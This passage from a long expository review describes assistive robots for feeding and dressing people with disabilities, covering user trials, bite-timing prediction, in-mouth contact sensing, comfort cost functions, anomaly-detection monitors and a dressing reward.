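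Ko wanted the fork to approach from below his line of sight, but it came in at eye level whatever he tried. This was probably because the arm has to wait where its wrist camera can see his face and then moves to his mouth in a straight line. A camera that could find his mouth from lower down might have allowed the approach he wanted, so this was partly a capability failure. But the robot was also working as designed, and Ko disliked how it approached him at every meal. Nanavati and colleagues list an approach from below among the improvements still to make.

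He had set five goals for the week and met three: eating dinner in front of the television, eating alongside a caregiver, and feeding himself while a caregiver did other work (the laundry). He could not meet the other two, eating breakfast and eating a snack while working. He types by dictation, so he cannot type with food in his mouth, and he cannot read while watching the arm. Television was easier because he could follow it by ear.

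Ko blamed his own expectation that he could ignore the robot, and by the end of the week he had come to think that food deserved his attention. The researchers' presence may also have contributed to the problem. He said that if they had not been waiting for him, he would have taken a bite, worked for half an hour and taken another. CREATE reports that a customized resting position did improve his snacking at work.

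The caregivers' concerns were more practical. They had no time to set up the arm on busy mornings, and Ko agreed that they could reasonably feed him themselves if it took too long. One complained that the robot could not handle enough of the foods he likes, such as ramen. Its equipment costs about $50,000, compared with $8,625 for an Obi and $6,500 for a Neater Eater. Ko still wanted the robot for relaxed dinners, and using it once a day may be enough to make it worth having.

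A week with one user cannot show how well the system would suit others. Ko had helped design the robot and co-authored the paper, so he knew the robot unusually well and had reasons to want it to succeed. Nanavati and colleagues recommend trials with other users and, eventually, trials without researchers present.

### Supervising with a full mouth

Variable autonomy depends on the person being able to intervene when the robot needs correcting. People with the least movement often cannot do this during meals, because they use their mouths both to eat and to control their devices.

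P1 controlled the robot by voice. After each bite he had to chew for about 30 seconds and then wait for a pause in the conversation before he could send the arm away, while the fork stayed in front of his face. These delays explained his slow meal better than the slower robot did. Choosing a piece of food took him a median of 22 seconds, compared with about six for the people who used touch, because voice control works well for pressing buttons but poorly for picking a point in a picture. It also responded to speech he had not meant as a command. When he said a number in conversation, his phone registered a button press.

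Ko clicks his joystick by sucking on a straw, which could make him choke if he did it while chewing. He also had to move his head around the fork to reach the joystick after taking a bite. P4 and P5 used their screens by hand and could send the arm away while their mouths were full.

Ko could use the switches beside his head with food in his mouth, but they worked only as an emergency stop. Pausing, going back and steering were all on the web page, which he controlled with a mouth-operated joystick. While he was chewing, he could therefore only stop the robot completely, and it then had to be restarted. A second head switch that only paused the arm, or moved it back a few centimetres, would be easy to try.

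Another approach is to reduce how often the person has to act. With auto-continue on, the arm moves away by itself when it detects an empty fork. But a bent fork or a shifted camera can cause detection errors at a moment when the person can hardly correct them. New kinds of control may help more. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) tested a wearable sensor in the home. The sensor reads muscle signals and lets people command a robot by attempting movements that paralysis prevents. This might leave the mouth free for eating, though the person would still have to watch the arm.

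Watching the robot also takes effort, and people stop doing it. P1 talked for about two minutes before he noticed the arm in front of his face, and P5 forgot for about a minute that she had to send it away. Neither was harmed, since a stationary fork is fairly safe. In 2020, participants eating alone tended to feel safer with the faster robot, while those talking to a caregiver tended to feel safer with the slower one. The difference was not significant, but it is consistent with people wanting more time to react when they are distracted.

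### A two-week trial and a spoon

*Study in Spoons* (Rainbolt, Sathanur and colleagues, 2026) mentions a "successful two-week deployment" of the fork-feeding arm, but cites the paper about Ko's five days. Nanavati's thesis, *Towards In-Home Deployments of Physically Assistive Robots*, also describes five days and ten meals. The two weeks may include preparation, or the figure may be a mistake, so it is not good evidence that anybody has used the robot at home for longer than Ko did.

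In the new work, the arm has a spoon, kept level by a motorized wrist, for foods such as soup, yoghurt and cereal that a fork can't pick up. The software still uses an older method of aiming for the centre of whatever piece of food the user selects, which makes sense when a fork has to pierce a strawberry. But it treats a bowl of pecans as one large piece, so the robot kept digging in the same spot. Once it had made a pit there, it scooped up almost nothing, even though there were still nuts around the edge.

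Rainbolt and colleagues showed videos of the spoon to a man with quadriplegia who often works with the group as a community researcher. He had used the arm before but had not eaten with the spoon. He expected to feel more comfortable with it than with a fork, because he found the fork's points frightening as they came towards his face. But keeping the spoon level limits the routes the arm can take, and some of the videos showed the arm rising above the person's head, which he said would have made him "kill-switch[] immediately".

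His priorities also differed from what the engineers had expected. They had worried that an odd-looking spoon would embarrass people, but he cared far more about whether it worked and wanted a deeper one to hold bigger mouthfuls. They had planned to wipe the spoon on the rim of the bowl to prevent drips. He disliked this because it would add time to every bite, and suggested moving the bowl closer to his face or fitting a guard under the spoon. The group dropped the wiping motion and decided to try moving the bowl first.

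## Eating with other people

Jonathan Ko ate some of his meals with a caregiver beside him, but people also eat with friends, at family dinners and on dates. Engineers have mostly designed feeding robots for someone eating alone. *Unintended Failures of Robot-Assisted Feeding in Social Contexts* (Nanavati, Alves-Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) uses filmed comic scenes to show what can go wrong at a shared table. One actor played the disabled user, in a wheelchair, and others played the companions. The robot picked up the food by itself, while a human operator decided when and how to bring it to the user's mouth.

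In one scene, the user has to say "Food, please" to get a bite. The table is too loud for the robot to detect the words, so the companions shush each other until it responds. The researchers call this a robot failure, because the setting stops the robot from doing what its designers intended. In another scene, the arm moves in front of the user's face, where it can easily find the mouth, but it blocks the user's view of the person opposite, who bobs up and down to see around it. The researchers call this a social failure, because the robot works as intended but its behaviour is rude in company.

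The first scene shows a capability failure, which a better microphone might fix. The second shows an alignment failure, because the robot's objective covers finding the mouth and delivering food but gives no weight to whether people can see each other. Like Ko's arm, this one waits where its camera can see the face. Even with a better camera, nothing in its objective would make it wait elsewhere unless somebody added a penalty for blocking the view.

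In some of the other scenes, the robot misreads the user. In one, it brings food when the user yawns, because its designers had treated every open mouth as a request. Annika's headrest button caused the same problem in the Danish care home. In another scene, the robot is supposed to wait until the user has finished speaking, but it brings the food when the user pauses to think.

### Ten people watch the videos

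In *Design Principles for Robot-Assisted Feeding in Social Contexts* (2023), Nanavati, Alves-Oliveira and colleagues used the same footage in interviews with ten people who depend on a caregiver to eat. The eight men and two women were aged 18 to 58, and none used a feeding robot. Tyler Schrenk, the community researcher who later helped design the Washington arm, led the interviews by video call, and most participants came through his contacts.

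Participants watched nine one-minute videos that showed each behaviour working and going wrong. Designers call such videos speculative because they show a possible product in use before anyone has built it. They let people react to a particular behaviour without having a robot at the table. They can also give viewers ideas, and some of the participants' worries, such as a robot that cannot hear over the noise, repeated what the videos had shown.

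Most participants preferred not to eat with other people. A 28-year-old woman said she tells people she has already eaten. A 34-year-old woman eats slowly to avoid choking and would need four times as long as her companions to get full, so she eats less with them and eats again at home. An 18-year-old man disliked sitting in a restaurant with his mouth open, which is how he shows caregivers that he is ready for a bite.

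Participants most often wanted to ask for a bite with a button, because nobody would notice it and little could go wrong. Some liked opening the mouth as a signal because anyone who can eat can do it. They thought voice commands might suit quiet places. Most reacted badly to a robot that decided for itself when to feed them. A 58-year-old man with multiple sclerosis said, "By giving the robot the command, you are controlling the robot."

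They also disliked having the arm wait in front of their face. One man cannot turn his head and has to take food from the front, but he still wanted the arm to wait at his side. He pointed out that if his wife sat next to him at a soccer game, the arm would be in front of her face instead.

On other questions they disagreed:

- **Sharing food.** The 34-year-old woman wanted her robot to feed close friends, as she would have done herself without a disability. Others did not consider sharing a priority.
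- **Being seen.** The 28-year-old woman said she probably wouldn't want a robot that drew more attention to her. A 40-year-old man expected to feel less self-conscious with a robot than when giving commands to a caregiver.
- **Control.** Some wanted to set the pace of the meal. Schrenk was willing to leave the pace to the robot, since caregivers already set it for him, but he wanted to choose the food. The man with the soccer example was happy to eat whatever the robot picked up.

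The researchers drew eight design principles from the interviews, including subtlety, control and reliability, and warned that these can conflict. For example, an arm that waits at the side is more subtle but may find the face less reliably. They did not interview caregivers or dining companions.

### When to bring the next bite

Engineers use the term "bite timing" for the choice of when to move food to the mouth. A bite that comes too early interrupts a sentence or arrives while the person is still chewing, and one that comes too late leaves them waiting. Good timing is harder because the robot is slow. Ondras, Anwar and colleagues found in *Human-Robot Commensality* (2022) that people take 1.8 seconds on average to bring food from the plate to the mouth, while their robot needed about nine seconds for its approach. The robot therefore has to start moving before the person wants the food,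 or make them wait.

| What starts the approach | What the user has to do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A timer | Nothing | It ignores talking and chewing |
| An open mouth | Face the camera and open wide | It feels awkward in company, and a yawn can trigger it |
| A button | Press it for every bite | It needs a reliable movement and gets tiring with small bites |
| A prediction from cameras at the table | Nothing | The user has no clear way to ask for food or put it off |
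| A prediction from sensors on the body | Stop chewing, talking and moving | Keeping still may be hard, or may not mean "yes" |

The user can press a button to decide when the robot offers a bite. A program that predicts the right moment has to learn from examples of good timing, so someone must choose whose meals to record.

### Ninety diners without disabilities

Ondras and colleagues recorded 90 students, faculty and staff, with an average age of 22, eating in groups of three. Participants brought their own food and talked while cameras and microphones recorded them. The researchers took the moment when somebody lifted food from the plate as the sign that they intended to eat. They then trained a neural network to make a yes-or-no prediction,

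y = F(U, L, R)

where U, L and R are the last six seconds of signals from the user and from the companions on the left and right. The signals include where people are looking, whether they are speaking, and the positions of their faces and bodies. For the user, the program also counts the bites so far and the time since the last one.

The network was right about 82% of the time, but always answering "yes" would have been right 72% of the time, because the researchers used almost three times as many clips with bites as without. They preferred a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, and the network scored 0.77. Much of what it had learned was how often people eat. Its accuracy fell to 78% without the user's bite count and time since the last bite, but by at most half a percentage point without any other single type of signal.

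For the robot, the researchers removed every signal from the user except the bite count and the time since the last bite, which lowered the score to 0.66. They removed the other signals for two reasons. People who cannot lift their arms move differently from the people in the recordings, and in early tests that included the user's speech, the robot never fed anyone who kept talking. People who feed themselves stop talking when they want to eat, but a person waiting for a robot has less reason to stop. The researchers decided that "some level of coercion is required" and noted that caregivers quietly do the same.

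They were right to worry about a talkative person going hungry, but their solution also removed the signal that would have let the robot detect that it was interrupting. The robot now acts when the companions' behaviour suggests that a diner would take a bite, even if the user is mid-sentence. A button would have avoided the problem by letting the user choose between eating and talking.

Ondras and colleagues tested the robot with ten new groups of three. One person in each group kept their upper body still and ate ten pieces of fruit from the robot. The researchers compared learned timing with a 44.5-second timer and with waiting for the person to open their mouth. After each bite except the first, everyone at the table compared its timing with that of the previous bite, and they preferred learned timing to both alternatives. However, their ratings of how early or late each bite was did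 not differ significantly between learned timing and waiting for an open mouth.

In the open-mouth version, the robot said before every bite, "When ready, look at me and open your mouth." Seven of the ten people eating with the robot complained about the voice, as did nine of their 20 companions. Participants found this version the most distracting, but the study cannot show how they would have felt about a silent robot that waited for an open mouth. One person who ate with the robot said it was sometimes distracting "when I was in the middle of a story". Another said the arm blocked eye contact, as in the acted scene.

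None of the participants in the robot test had a mobility impairment. Ondras and colleagues expected the timing to work equally well for people with spinal cord injuries, since the program does not use the user's movements, but they left testing this for later research.

### Glasses and a throat microphone

*WAFFLE* moves the sensors from the table to the user. A motion sensor on a pair of glasses picks up head movement and chewing, and a microphone against the throat picks up swallowing and speech. The microphone does not record other people's voices, so noise in a restaurant should interfere less.

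Fourteen people without impairments provided the training data while strapped into a wheelchair and eating from an Obi feeding robot. Six of them held down a button to bring the spoon closer and released it to stop. The other eight believed the robot was acting by itself, but a researcher was working the button. The researcher was instructed to stop the spoon while the participant was talking and generally to advance it while the companion was talking. The data from these eight people therefore taught the program when the researchers thought it was polite to bring the spoon closer.

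The program predicts how many seconds remain until the next bite and updates the prediction twice a second. The robot advances if the prediction is at or below a threshold and stops if it is above. For example, if the program predicts a bite in five seconds, the robot stays still with a threshold of four seconds and moves with a threshold of six. The user can choose a level from 1, the most cautious, to 5, the most assertive.

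The predictions were off by 2.83 seconds on average, only slightly better than the 3.25 seconds from always guessing the average wait. The robot can work despite such errors because it can stop partway whenever the user starts chewing or talking again, and because the user may find many different moments acceptable.

Fifteen other people without impairments, aged 19 to 28, compared this method with a 45-second timer and an open mouth, again with a spoken prompt. They ate alone and then with a researcher who made conversation, or the other way round. These are the numbers who said that the bites had come at the right time:

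| Method | Eating alone | Eating in company |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | 0 | 8 |
| Open mouth | 9 | 5 |
| Wearable sensors | 13 | 8 |

The sensors were clearly best for people eating alone, for whom 45 seconds is a long wait with nothing else to do. In company, where the wait passes quickly in conversation, the timer did equally well on this question, although ten of the fifteen still ranked the sensors first.

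Some participants complained about using the sensors in company. One, who speaks slowly and pauses between ideas, felt the robot was "smothering me with food when I was hoping to talk" and preferred the timer because it was predictable. Another liked the sensors best but found them slightly distracting in conversation, because they sometimes triggered the robot to bring food while the companion was still speaking, which the researchers' guidelines had treated as a good time to eat. A third, who was happy to talk with food in their mouth, said "this isn't 1700s france" and resented having to stay unnaturally still to be fed.

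The two disabled people who tried the system at home liked it. The woman with multiple sclerosis called its timing "way better" than that of her caregivers, who offer food while she is chewing or get distracted by the television. She chose level 5, and the man with a spinal cord injury used level 1. This suggests that people need different settings, although he tried no other level. Each ate only six bites alone and six in company.

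The woman also said that the most she had to think about was "shutting up and not moving, so I can eat". She did not mind, but somebody with a head tremor might find it impossible. People had no direct way to refuse a bite. One of the fifteen noted that they would have to chew, talk or pretend to chew instead.

### Restaurants on a storyboard

Kashyap and colleagues asked five women and one man with disabilities to each imagine a restaurant meal, such as a family dinner or a business lunch, with a robot. Four needed help with the whole meal, and two with tasks such as cutting food. The participants described each scene aloud, and an image generator turned the description into a picture. After making six pictures, each participant discussed nine moments in the story, such as waiting for food or sharing it.

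This brought up wishes the videos had not covered. Participants wanted a robot to raise a glass for a toast, carry plates at a buffet, fetch a shared dish from the middle of the table and take a bank card out of a wallet. But a picture doesn't show how slow, noisy or expensive such a robot would be. The generator also misrepresented some participants' abilities, and participants became less willing to correct its mistakes as they tired. The researchers therefore analysed what people had said and left out the pictures.

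Kashyap and colleagues sum up what participants wanted as "white glove service", meaning attentive, highly personal hospitality. They wanted the robot to check on them now and then but otherwise stay in the background. One participant thought a beep would be enough communication. Another suggested red, yellow and green lights so that she would know when the arm was about to move.

A good waiter also anticipates what people want. Kashyap and colleagues give examples such as preparing to pay as the meal ends, where a wrong guess does little harm. A wrong guess while feeding someone is more serious, so their findings conflict only partly with the earlier interviews, in which most people disliked the idea of automatic feeding. Participants in the Kashyap study also wanted to stay in charge at the table, so the robot would lift the glass for a toast only when the user told it to.

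They disagreed most about the robot's character. One woman imagined a robot called Claire that would introduce itself, have pretend food on its own plate and settle the argument over who pays. The man wanted bright colours and a bow tie but said a person-like robot would irritate him. Another woman wanted it small so it would not distract anyone, and another wanted it black instead of white.

### The average diner

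Both prediction systems learned from people without disabilities, on the assumption that good timing carries over to people who need help. Some evidence supports this. The first program predicted bites better than chance, mainly from what the companions were doing, so diners coordinate with each other. The woman with multiple sclerosis had told her caregivers to feed her while the other person was talking, and many of the 90 diners said they timed their own bites the same way. The average diner's habits are therefore a reasonable first guess about when to offer food.

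They are a worse guide for someone who physically needs to eat at a different pace. The woman who eats slowly to avoid choking already feels pressure to keep up with others, and a robot that matched the other diners' pace would add to it. Even the 90 diners did not agree on a rule, and several said they eat whenever they want. Ondras and colleagues also leave open whether the timing would suit groups from other cultures.

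Everyone in the 90-person dataset fed themselves, so the recordings cannot show whether a robot should introduce itself, offer a friend a taste or respond to spoken commands in a restaurant. More recordings of the same kind would not help, just as more frontal approaches would not have taught the simulated feeding robot to stop at the mouth. Averaging disabled users' answers would not help either, because a choice such as whether the robot introduces itself to the table has no middle option.

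The person using the robot has to make these choices. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) tested ways of asking ten adults with severe physical impairments how fast a robot should move, how close it should come and how often it should notify them. The study's robot fetched objects in a simulated kitchen, and the researchers deliberately left out feeding.

The participant who felt smothered by the sensors suggested combining two ways of timing bites. The robot would start its approach when the person opened their mouth, and slow or stop if the sensors detected that the person had begun talking again. Replacing the open mouth with a button would give the 2023 interviewees the control they asked for, and the learned timing would be used only to slow or stop the robot. This would be easy to test, but neither timing study compared its predictions with a button, the option disabled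 people had wanted most.

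## Feeding inside the mouth

Many feeding robots stop the fork just short of the lips, so the person has to lean in, which some people cannot do. In *Feel the Bite*, Jenamani, Stabile and colleagues (2024) tested a robot that puts the food in the mouth. Nine of the 13 disabled people who tried it could not lean forward to a fork held five centimetres away. Others can lean but find it exhausting to do so for every mouthful.

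A robot that puts a fork in someone's mouth has to work out what kind of contact it has made. The Washington arm stops if it meets one newton of force on its way to the face, which is sensible when the fork should not be touching anything. Inside the mouth, however, the fork brushes the lips, teeth and tongue, and the person finally bites on it. A robot that withdraws at the first touch may take the food away before the person can eat it, but ignoring contact is dangerous because a muscle spasm can throw the person's head onto the fork.

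### Finding a mouth behind a fork

The robot also has to know where the mouth is. A camera on its wrist has a good view of the face until the fork gets close and blocks it. Earlier in-mouth systems avoided the problem by locating the mouth once, before the approach, so the person then had to keep still.

Jenamani and colleagues put one camera above the utensil and another below it, and trained a neural network to fit a three-dimensional model of the person's head to both pictures. Distance readings near the utensil are unreliable, so the software lines up the model with the rest of the face to infer where the mouth is. To train the network, the researchers photographed people without a utensil, edited forks and spoons into the pictures, and taught the network to give the same answer for the edited pictures as for the originals.

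For two people who were not in the network's training pictures, the typical error was 3.7 millimetres. In the same system, the error was 4.7 millimetres with an existing face model, and 83 and 110 millimetres with methods from two earlier feeding robots. The correct answers came from software that analysed the unobstructed pictures, so these errors measure how much the utensil disturbs the estimate, which is not quite the same as how close a fork would come to a real mouth.

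Fifteen volunteers without mobility limitations then compared a robot that tracked the mouth continuously with one that located it only once. As the food approached, the volunteers turned their heads, began to talk or imitated a spasm. The robot without continuous tracking aimed at the mouth's old position and kept approaching during the talking and the spasm. The tracking robot followed the mouth, paused when the mouth closed and backed away during the spasm. The volunteers rated the tracking robot higher in all three situations.

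### A bite, a spasm or a push of the tongue

Jenamani and colleagues distinguish four kinds of contact. The arm can respond either by continuing towards a target position or by yielding in a way that reduces the force on the utensil.

| Contact | Response |
|---|---|
| The utensil bumps the mouth on the way in | Keep moving towards the target |
| The tongue pushes the utensil to a better place | Yield, and remember the place |
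| A spasm moves the head while the utensil is inside | Yield, then return to the remembered place |
| The person bites | Move the utensil out |

Some people can chew only on one side and push the utensil with their tongue to show a carer where the food should go. A spasm also moves the utensil but doesn't reflect what the person wants. A robot that mistook a spasm for a deliberate push might start delivering food to wherever the last spasm had left the fork.

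To teach the robot the difference, six people without mobility limitations acted out 3,072 contacts. The program classifies each contact from its first tenth of a second, using the force on the utensil and the position of the face. The researchers scored it with F1, which falls when the program misses a kind of contact or reports one that did not happen. It scored 0.87 out of a possible 1 on people it had not trained on, compared with 0.83 using force alone and 0.65 using the cameras alone.

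Fourteen other volunteers, aged 21 to 27, tested whether the distinctions matter. An occupational therapist coached them to act as someone who can bite only on the right side and has sudden head movements. Each volunteer tried four versions of the robot:

| What the robot could distinguish | What happened |
|---|---|
| All four kinds of contact | It yielded to the tongue and to spasms, and remembered the right side |
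| Bumps, bites and other contact inside the mouth | It yielded comfortably but did not remember the side |
| Bites and everything else | It was hard to push, and pressed significantly harder during spasms |
| Nothing, so any contact counted as a bite | It withdrew at the first touch, and volunteers found it the least satisfying |

The rule in the last row came from *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (2022). The 11 participants in that study had rated its robot the most comfortable and safest of the in-mouth robots they tried. The two results are compatible if the rule fails only for people who cannot keep still.

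For this comparison, the researchers gave the robot the correct type of each contact. The ratings therefore show the value of knowing what a contact means, but not how well the robot would have done if it had classified the contacts itself. When the program was later run on the recorded contacts, its F1 score was only 0.72. The score rose to 0.77 after further training on about ten examples of each kind of contact from the person being fed.

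If the robot mistakes a spasm for a push of the tongue, it still yields, and the person gets the next mouthful in the wrong place. Mistaking a spasm for a bite is more dangerous, because the robot starts pulling the fork out while the mouth is jerking. A single score counts both mistakes equally, so a robot could improve its score without becoming safer.

### Thirteen people at three sites

The researchers then tested the complete system with eight women and five men, aged 25 to 49, who all needed help with eating. Five had spinal cord injuries. The others had multiple sclerosis, spinal muscular atrophy, cerebral palsy, arthrogryposis (stiff joints from birth) or schizencephaly (a rare malformation of the brain). They ate cantaloupe from a fork and yoghurt from a spoon at a laboratory in Ithaca, a medical centre in New York City and one participant's home in Connecticut.

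The people being fed had different diagnoses and different physical limits on how they could eat. One man could bite only with his left molars and would gag if the utensil pressed on his tongue. Two people could not open their mouths very wide. A woman with multiple sclerosis had spasms that moved her towards the fork.

Jenamani and colleagues report that the robot successfully fed all 13 and that participants rated it highly for comfort and safety. They do not say how many mouthfuls failed or needed a second attempt. One man had worried that the utensil would go too deep, but it did not. The parents of the woman with schizencephaly were pleasantly surprised and said, "When she moved her mouth, it moved with her." This is encouraging, although the account comes from her parents and not from the woman herself.

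The complaints were about how well the robot suited individual users. One woman with a small mouth opening found the spoon too big. One participant thought the robot was a little too fast, and another thought it was too slow.

The four people who could lean forward also tried a robot that stopped outside the mouth. One preferred in-mouth feeding because it "requires no movement of the neck", and two said their preference would depend on how they felt that day. The fourth always preferred to take the food herself, since she could then position it as she liked. She would not have that choice with a robot that offered only in-mouth feeding.

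None of the 13 participants tried an in-mouth robot that could not classify contacts, so the trial does not show how much this ability contributed to their ratings. They also ate only a few mouthfuls per session, so a program that confuses a spasm with a bite once in a hundred mouthfuls could easily have completed a session without making that error.

### What engineers meant by comfort

Jenamani and colleagues asked people whether they were comfortable. Researchers can also write comfort into the robot's objective, which requires defining it before anyone has eaten. Belkhale, Gordon and colleagues (2021) did this in *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer* for foods such as a whole baby carrot, which may stick out sideways from the fork.

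The efficiency cost is the cube root of the share of the food left outside the mouth. It is 1 if all the food is outside, 0.79 if half is, and 0.5 if an eighth is.

Their comfort cost measures how far the robot intrudes on the person's space, so a high value means less comfort. They based it on research into personal space, much of it about robots moving around people, and on surveys in which people with mobility impairments asked for things like an arm that did not block their view. They imagined a cone that starts at the mouth and widens away from the face. Inside the cone, the arm costs little. For any point on the robot or the food, the cost is

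1 − exp(−k x² / z²)

where z is the point's distance in front of the face, x is its distance from a line running straight out of the mouth, and k is a weight that is larger above the mouth than below it. With k set to 1 for illustration, a part of the arm 10 cm off the line costs 0.06 when it is 40 cm from the face and 0.63 when it is 10 cm away. The software averages this over the points in front of the face.

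To choose a path, the planner looks for a low value of

Σ [step length × (1 + w₁C)] + w₂C_end + w₃E

where Σ means adding up the steps of the path, C is the comfort cost of a step, C_end is the comfort cost of the final position, E is the efficiency cost and the three w's are weights. Belkhale and colleagues tried many weights on more than 500 simulated pieces of food:

| Weighting | Comfort cost | Efficiency cost |
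|---|---|---|
| Mostly comfort | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Balanced | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Mostly efficiency | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| Shortest path only | 0.79 | 0.91 |

The first row shows a small alignment failure. A robot weighted mostly toward comfort, as defined here, stays out of the person's space and leaves most of the food outside the mouth. The balanced weights fix this with almost no loss of comfort, and the researchers used them on the real robot.

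Six non-disabled people, aged 19 to 55, then ate carrots in four orientations. Covid-19 had prevented the researchers from recruiting disabled people. Participants rated the balanced robot significantly higher for comfort and ease than one that always used the same final position, and ranked it above the comfort-only and efficiency-only versions. But they did not find the comfort-only version significantly more comfortable than the efficiency-only one.

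Six people may be too few to detect a difference. Belkhale and colleagues also point out that their definition covers only the path, while awkwardly placed food and a jittery arm can also cause discomfort. The wording of the question may have contributed, since participants rated whether they were "able to comfortably take a bite", and a carrot that barely reaches the mouth is hard to bite comfortably. Participants' comments did support part of the definition. They disliked the arm coming close to their faces and said it should have approached from underneath, as Jonathan Ko wanted at home.

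Belkhale and colleagues decided against using force to measure the comfort of the meals because an ordinary bite often puts more force on the fork than the small knocks that make feeding unpleasant. They did use force to control the arm. When the force exceeded about 0.25 newtons, the arm stopped following its path and moved to relieve the pressure.

*Simulating Safe Bite Transfer in Robot-Assisted Feeding with a Soft Head* (San, Ravichandram and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless defined comfort as the least contact force. The study varied the angle and depth at which a spoon entered a simulated head with soft skin and a moving jaw. The best method was to move the spoon, which had a 60-millimetre bowl, straight in to a depth of 70 millimetres and then straight out. The simulated head kept still and had no detailed tongue. This method might be the worst option available for the man who gags when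 a utensil presses on his tongue and can chew only on the left.

### An alarm for anything unusual

A robot can also watch for problems without having a predefined category for each kind. Researchers at Georgia Tech developed such a monitor for the PR2, a two-armed robot on wheels that cost $400,000 when it went on sale in 2010. The PR2 held a bowl in one hand and a utensil in the other. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (Park, Hoshi and colleagues, 2019) describes how the robot placed the utensil's tip four centimetres inside the mouth by default, which the user could adjust in one-centimetre steps.

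*A Multimodal Anomaly Detector for Robot-Assisted Feeding Using an LSTM-based Variational Autoencoder* (Park, Hoshi and Kemp, 2017) describes one version of the monitor. Twenty times a second, it takes in 17 signals: the loudness of sounds, the force on the utensil in three directions, the effort of the arm's seven joints, and the positions of the spoon and the mouth. A neural network trained only on normal feeding compresses these signals into three numbers and tries to reconstruct the originals. It does this well for normal feeding and badly for anything unfamiliar, so a poor reconstruction suggests that something is wrong.

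Some stages of a normal mouthful are harder to reconstruct than others. The monitor therefore raises the alarm when

error score > score expected at this stage + c

where c is a number the engineers choose. A small c makes the monitor sensitive, and a large one makes it tolerant.

The researchers tested it on 12 kinds of trouble:

- **Actions by the person:** touching the robot, eating aggressively, knocking the utensil, making a sound, or missing the utensil.
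- **Problems around the meal:** a hidden face, a mouth out of reach, a collision with an object, or background noise.
- **Faults in the robot:** missing the mouth, hitting the person with the utensil, or freezing.

Eight able-bodied people took part in 192 normal feeds and 160 in which they, the experimenters or the robot caused one of these problems. Given one normal feed and one problem feed picked at random, the monitor would score the problem feed higher about 87% of the time. The figure was 81% for the group's previous method and would be 50% for guessing. These figures compare monitors across all values of c, whereas a robot's error rates in use depend on the value chosen.

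The participants were also told not to move their upper bodies, so a person with frequent spasms might set off the alarm several times during an ordinary meal.

### Choosing how often to be wrong

Suppose a person eats 1,000 mouthfuls in 11 days, at about 30 per meal, and something dangerous happens in 10 of them. With invented but plausible rates, two settings of c might work out like this:

| | Sensitive setting | Tolerant setting |
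|---|---|---|
| Dangerous mouthfuls caught | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Dangerous mouthfuls missed | 1 | 4 |
| False alarms in 990 normal mouthfuls | 99 | 10 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 8% | 38% |

The sensitive monitor interrupts each meal with about three false alarms. The tolerant one raises about one false alarm every three meals, but misses three more of the dangerous mouthfuls. Laboratory data can hide this problem because the researchers deliberately stage so many incidents. On the 352 test feeds, the sensitive monitor's rates would have produced 144 real alarms and 19 false ones, making 88% of alarms real.

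False alarms are irritating and could also make feeding less safe. When the PR2's monitor detects trouble, the arm stops and goes back to where it started, and the person has to ask for the mouthful again. Someone who has put up with this three times a meal might reasonably ask to have the monitor switched off, which would leave them without its protection.

Park and colleagues tested a feeding robot in the laboratory with eight people with motor impairments, aged 23 to 72, who ate yoghurt and fruit. They made the monitor less sensitive to avoid false alarms, since an experimenter was standing by with a stop button. The robot succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts, and the one failure happened because a participant pressed stop by accident. Each person was supposed to take 20 mouthfuls, which would have made 160 attempts, and the paper does not explain the lower total.

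Participants gave the robot an average of 4.75 out of 5 for comfort and 4.5 for safety, and rated their usual way of eating 2.88 for comfort. Several had found the robot's size intimidating at first, and one woman felt threatened when its thick arm came towards her. The results are good evidence that the PR2 could feed people in a supervised session. They provide little evidence about the monitor, which had been turned down and had almost nothing to detect.

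A longer test had more problems. Park, who is not disabled, ate from the robot on 22 days, and 16 of 444 feedings failed. The causes included a camera fault, collisions, a freeze and false alarms from the monitor.

Henry Evans, who had helped to develop the system, was at greater risk because he is quadriplegic, cannot speak, and has difficulty chewing and swallowing. He used the robot at home for more than 130 feeds over three days, sitting upright and eating yoghurt to reduce the chance of food entering his airway. The researchers concluded that users like him may need an alarm that calls a caregiver, since pulling the spoon away does not help someone who is already choking.

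### In-mouth feeding in 2025 and 2026

The home tests of *WAFFLE* in 2025 included in-mouth feeding for the man with a spinal cord injury. The arm was part of *FEAST*, a system that Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) designed for users to personalize. The man said he liked the method because he was "in control of the meal".

The researchers had made the arm finish the last five centimetres of its approach whatever the wearable sensors detected, so that opening the mouth would not stop it by accident. This is the same trade-off as in the PR2's monitor, since a person who starts talking when the fork is four centimetres away can no longer stop it by talking. The robot's other safety features stayed on.

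Some new robots still detect the mouth's position only once. *Demonstration-Based Robotic Feeding Using Dynamic Movement Primitives* (2026) describes an arm that learns scooping and feeding movements from a person's demonstrations and adapts them to the positions of the tray and the mouth. It then moves the spoon to where it first detected the mouth. The movement may look more natural than a programmed one, but if the person turns to answer the phone, the spoon could still hit their cheek.

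Mechanical parts can provide protection when the software is wrong. *Design of a Breakaway Utensil Attachment for Enhanced Safety in Robot-Assisted Feeding* (2025) argues that feeding makes contact unavoidable, and that inaccurate sensors, delays or unexpected faults can make software safeguards fail. Belkhale and colleagues had used a similar idea, a fork mount designed to come out of the robot's grip under too much force, though this never happened in their study. Such a mount doesn't classify the contact, so it would also give way when someone simply bites hard.

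## Dressing a moving arm

A dressing robot mostly touches people through cloth. It grips a garment near the shoulder opening and draws the sleeve over the hand, along the forearm, round the elbow and up to the shoulder. A sensor in the robot's wrist measures the pull on the fabric but cannot detect where on the arm the fabric is tight. The sleeve also hides more of the arm from the camera as the robot pulls it on.

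Most researchers have worked on only one sleeve. Liu, Han and Wang (2026), in *Dual-Arm Robot-Assisted Dressing with Differentiable Clothing Simulation*, explain that the second is harder because once one arm is in a coat, the coat can't move freely to meet the other. Even with one sleeve, there is the question of how hard the robot should pull.

### What the robot earns for a sleeve

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *One Policy to Dress Them All*, give a complete dressing reward, which later studies from the same group at Carnegie Mellon University reuse. At each step of a simulated run, the robot receives the sum of these amounts:

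| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The sleeve is not on the arm yet | Minus the distance from its opening to the fingers |
| The sleeve is on the forearm | The length of forearm covered |
| The sleeve is past the elbow | The forearm's length, plus five times the length of upper arm covered |
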